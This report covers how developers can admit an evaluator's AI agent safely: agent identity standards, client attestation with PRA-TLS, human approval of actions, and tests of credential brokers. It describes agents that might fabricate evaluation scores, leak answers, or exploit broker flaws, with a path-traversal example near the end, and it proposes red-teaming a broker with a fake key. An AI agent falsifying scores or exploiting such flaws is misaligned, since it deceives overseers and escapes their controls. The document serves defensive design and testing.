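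NIST began in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Its first project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help a developer decide how to admit an evaluator's agent. The paper received more than 600 responses, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned in November.

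*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

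MCP's authorisation rules follow the draft of OAuth 2.1. Since June 2025 they have required servers to accept only tokens issued for them, and have forbidden servers to pass a client's token on to another service. This stops one tool from reusing an agent's token elsewhere. But Ganesan notes that MCP uses ordinary bearer tokens by default and doesn't specify where the client keeps its keys. An evaluator and a developer who connect through MCP therefore have to agree on key-bound tokens themselves.

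### Proving which agent software is connecting

A developer may also want evidence that the evaluator's machine is running the agreed agent software. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol for attesting a client program. It is designed for ordinary applications that use an enclave protecting a single program, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone, but the same procedure could apply to an AI agent's software.

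1. The client's enclave starts a TLS connection and receives a nonce from the developer's server.
2. It passes the nonce through the client program to a trusted background program, the Attester Daemon.
3. The daemon hashes the client program's code and joins the result to the nonce. The machine's security chip signs this together with a record of the software that started with the machine.
4. A second enclave encrypts the nonce with a key that only enclaves on the same machine, from the same software maker, can derive. The client's enclave checks the result, which exposes a report relayed from another computer.
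5. The client's enclave puts the evidence in its certificate, and the developer's server compares it with the expected values.

Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for checking protocols, to prove that, under their assumptions, an attacker can't replay, alter, forge or relay the evidence. Their model treats TLS as a secure channel and leaves out the handshake, so the proofs don't rule out faults in how the attestation and TLS fit together, where other researchers found relay attacks. The proofs also assume that nobody compromises the operating system's core or the daemon.

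In the prototype, which used Intel SGX, opening a connection took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 for plain TLS. The delay would be unnoticeable if the agent sent all 500 prompts over one connection, but opening a new one for each prompt would add about 11 minutes.

The evidence identifies the program's code, which may have little influence on what an agent does. The program often just passes text to and from a model on another company's server, so its hash stays the same even if someone changes the model, the instructions or the documents the agent reads. A prompt injection doesn't change the hash either.

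Attesting the broker is more useful because a broker is a small, ordinary program with fixed rules that a reviewer can read. In Ganesan's cloud version, the agent's keys become available only after the environment passes attestation.

### Which actions need a person

Approving every prompt would be impractical. At 20 seconds each, 500 approvals would take nearly three hours, and most of the prompts would look the same. The researcher can instead approve the whole job once and let the broker enforce the terms.

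Kenney and colleagues recommend separate approval for deleting data, publishing outside the organisation, changing permissions, exporting in bulk, altering live systems and making expensive requests. For this evaluation, the agent should also need the researcher's approval to switch to a version of the model without safeguards, fine-tune a model or add a recipient for the results.

In Ganesan's design, the request appears on the person's own device, and the signature covers only that action, so the agent can't reuse the signature for another. The broker should write the description of the action from the request itself, because an agent could describe a harmful action misleadingly.

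People often approve requests without reading them. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents teach users to click "allow" by reflex when they ask for permission too often. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, raised the same concern in 2025, according to Biometric Update. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which someone with a stolen password sends login requests until the victim accepts one. An attacker got into Uber this way in September 2022, when a contractor accepted a request after refusing several.

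NIST gives no figures for AI agents, but research on other kinds of consent supports the concern. *Trained to Accept?* (Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, 2010) tested variants of a consent dialog on about 80,000 users of a privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. These users cared enough about privacy to install the tool, so an interest in security doesn't prevent habitual acceptance. A security team can measure this habit by occasionally inserting a request that should be refused, such as one for 5,000 prompts instead of 500, and counting how many are approved.

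Some AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a sequence of actions in advance. This suits the evaluation because its steps are known. NIST also points out that agents can request passwords through MCP's feature for asking users questions, though MCP's own rules warn against this.

### What tests of brokers have found

Measurements of credential brokers are scarce. On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's broker, Corvic Security Vault. They ran code in the sandbox where an agent's programs would run and tried to find the credential by searching the program's settings and 12 common file locations, then sending requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. They also tried two unrelated services to see whether the broker would send the credential to the wrong place.

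All 16 checks gave the expected result. The code could use a GitHub account without having its credential, and the researchers didn't find the credential anywhere they looked. A second connection, to an economic statistics service, failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. This failure doesn't lower the score, because the researchers judged whether a connection works separately from whether it leaks credentials.

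This is reasonable evidence that the broker does its basic job, but not that it would withstand an attack. The checks were a fixed list, and no capable agent tried to break in. They also left out redirects, in which a server directs the broker to send its request to another address. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection test against a system that uses the broker.

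They also scored eight threats by their own judgement, on a scale up to 25. The broker lowered the score for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, and for prompt injection from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The exact numbers mean little, but a broker does not narrow the permissions of a token that allows too much.

Other designs have less evidence behind them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker and a plan for testing it. Ganesan has not built a full version of the Agent Authenticator.

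### What a broker can't prevent

An agent can do harm with permitted requests. It could use its 500 prompts to get dangerous instructions from the model, or make up scores to finish sooner. The evaluator can check for false scores by regrading a random sample of the answers in the broker's log. If the agent falsified 25 of the 500 scores, checking 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. To stop the agent from passing answers to an outsider, the evaluator also has to block every route out of the machine the agent runs on, except the broker.

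A compromised broker is worse than a compromised agent because it may hold the credentials for many jobs. In mid-2024 Hugging Face said it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored on its platform, and advised them to replace their credentials. Using a separate broker for each evaluation limits such a loss to one job's credentials, but gives administrators more brokers to update.

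An attacker who controls the broker could also rewrite its log. Ganesan proposes chaining the records together with hashes and including the latest hash in each request. The developer then has an independent copy of each hash, so if someone changed an earlier record, the log's hashes would no longer match the developer's copies.

The agent also has to be able to reach the broker, which gives it a chance to exploit any flaw there. Suppose the broker accepts a web path from the agent and checks only that it starts with /models/playful-panda/. The agent could ask for

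/models/playful-panda/../other-model

and, because ".." means "go up one level", the developer's server might send the request to a different model. A broker that accepts only a request number and a prompt avoids this particular flaw.

In October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA told organisations to expect AI agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The advice is part of their published practices for AI training and evaluation, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes.

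Ganesan's design doesn't cover an attacker with administrator rights on the developer's computer, and an agent that is good at hacking might obtain those rights, so the broker should run on a different machine from the agent. Before the real evaluation, the team can load the broker with a fake key, tell a capable agent to steal it or to get a 501st answer, and fix any flaws the agent finds.
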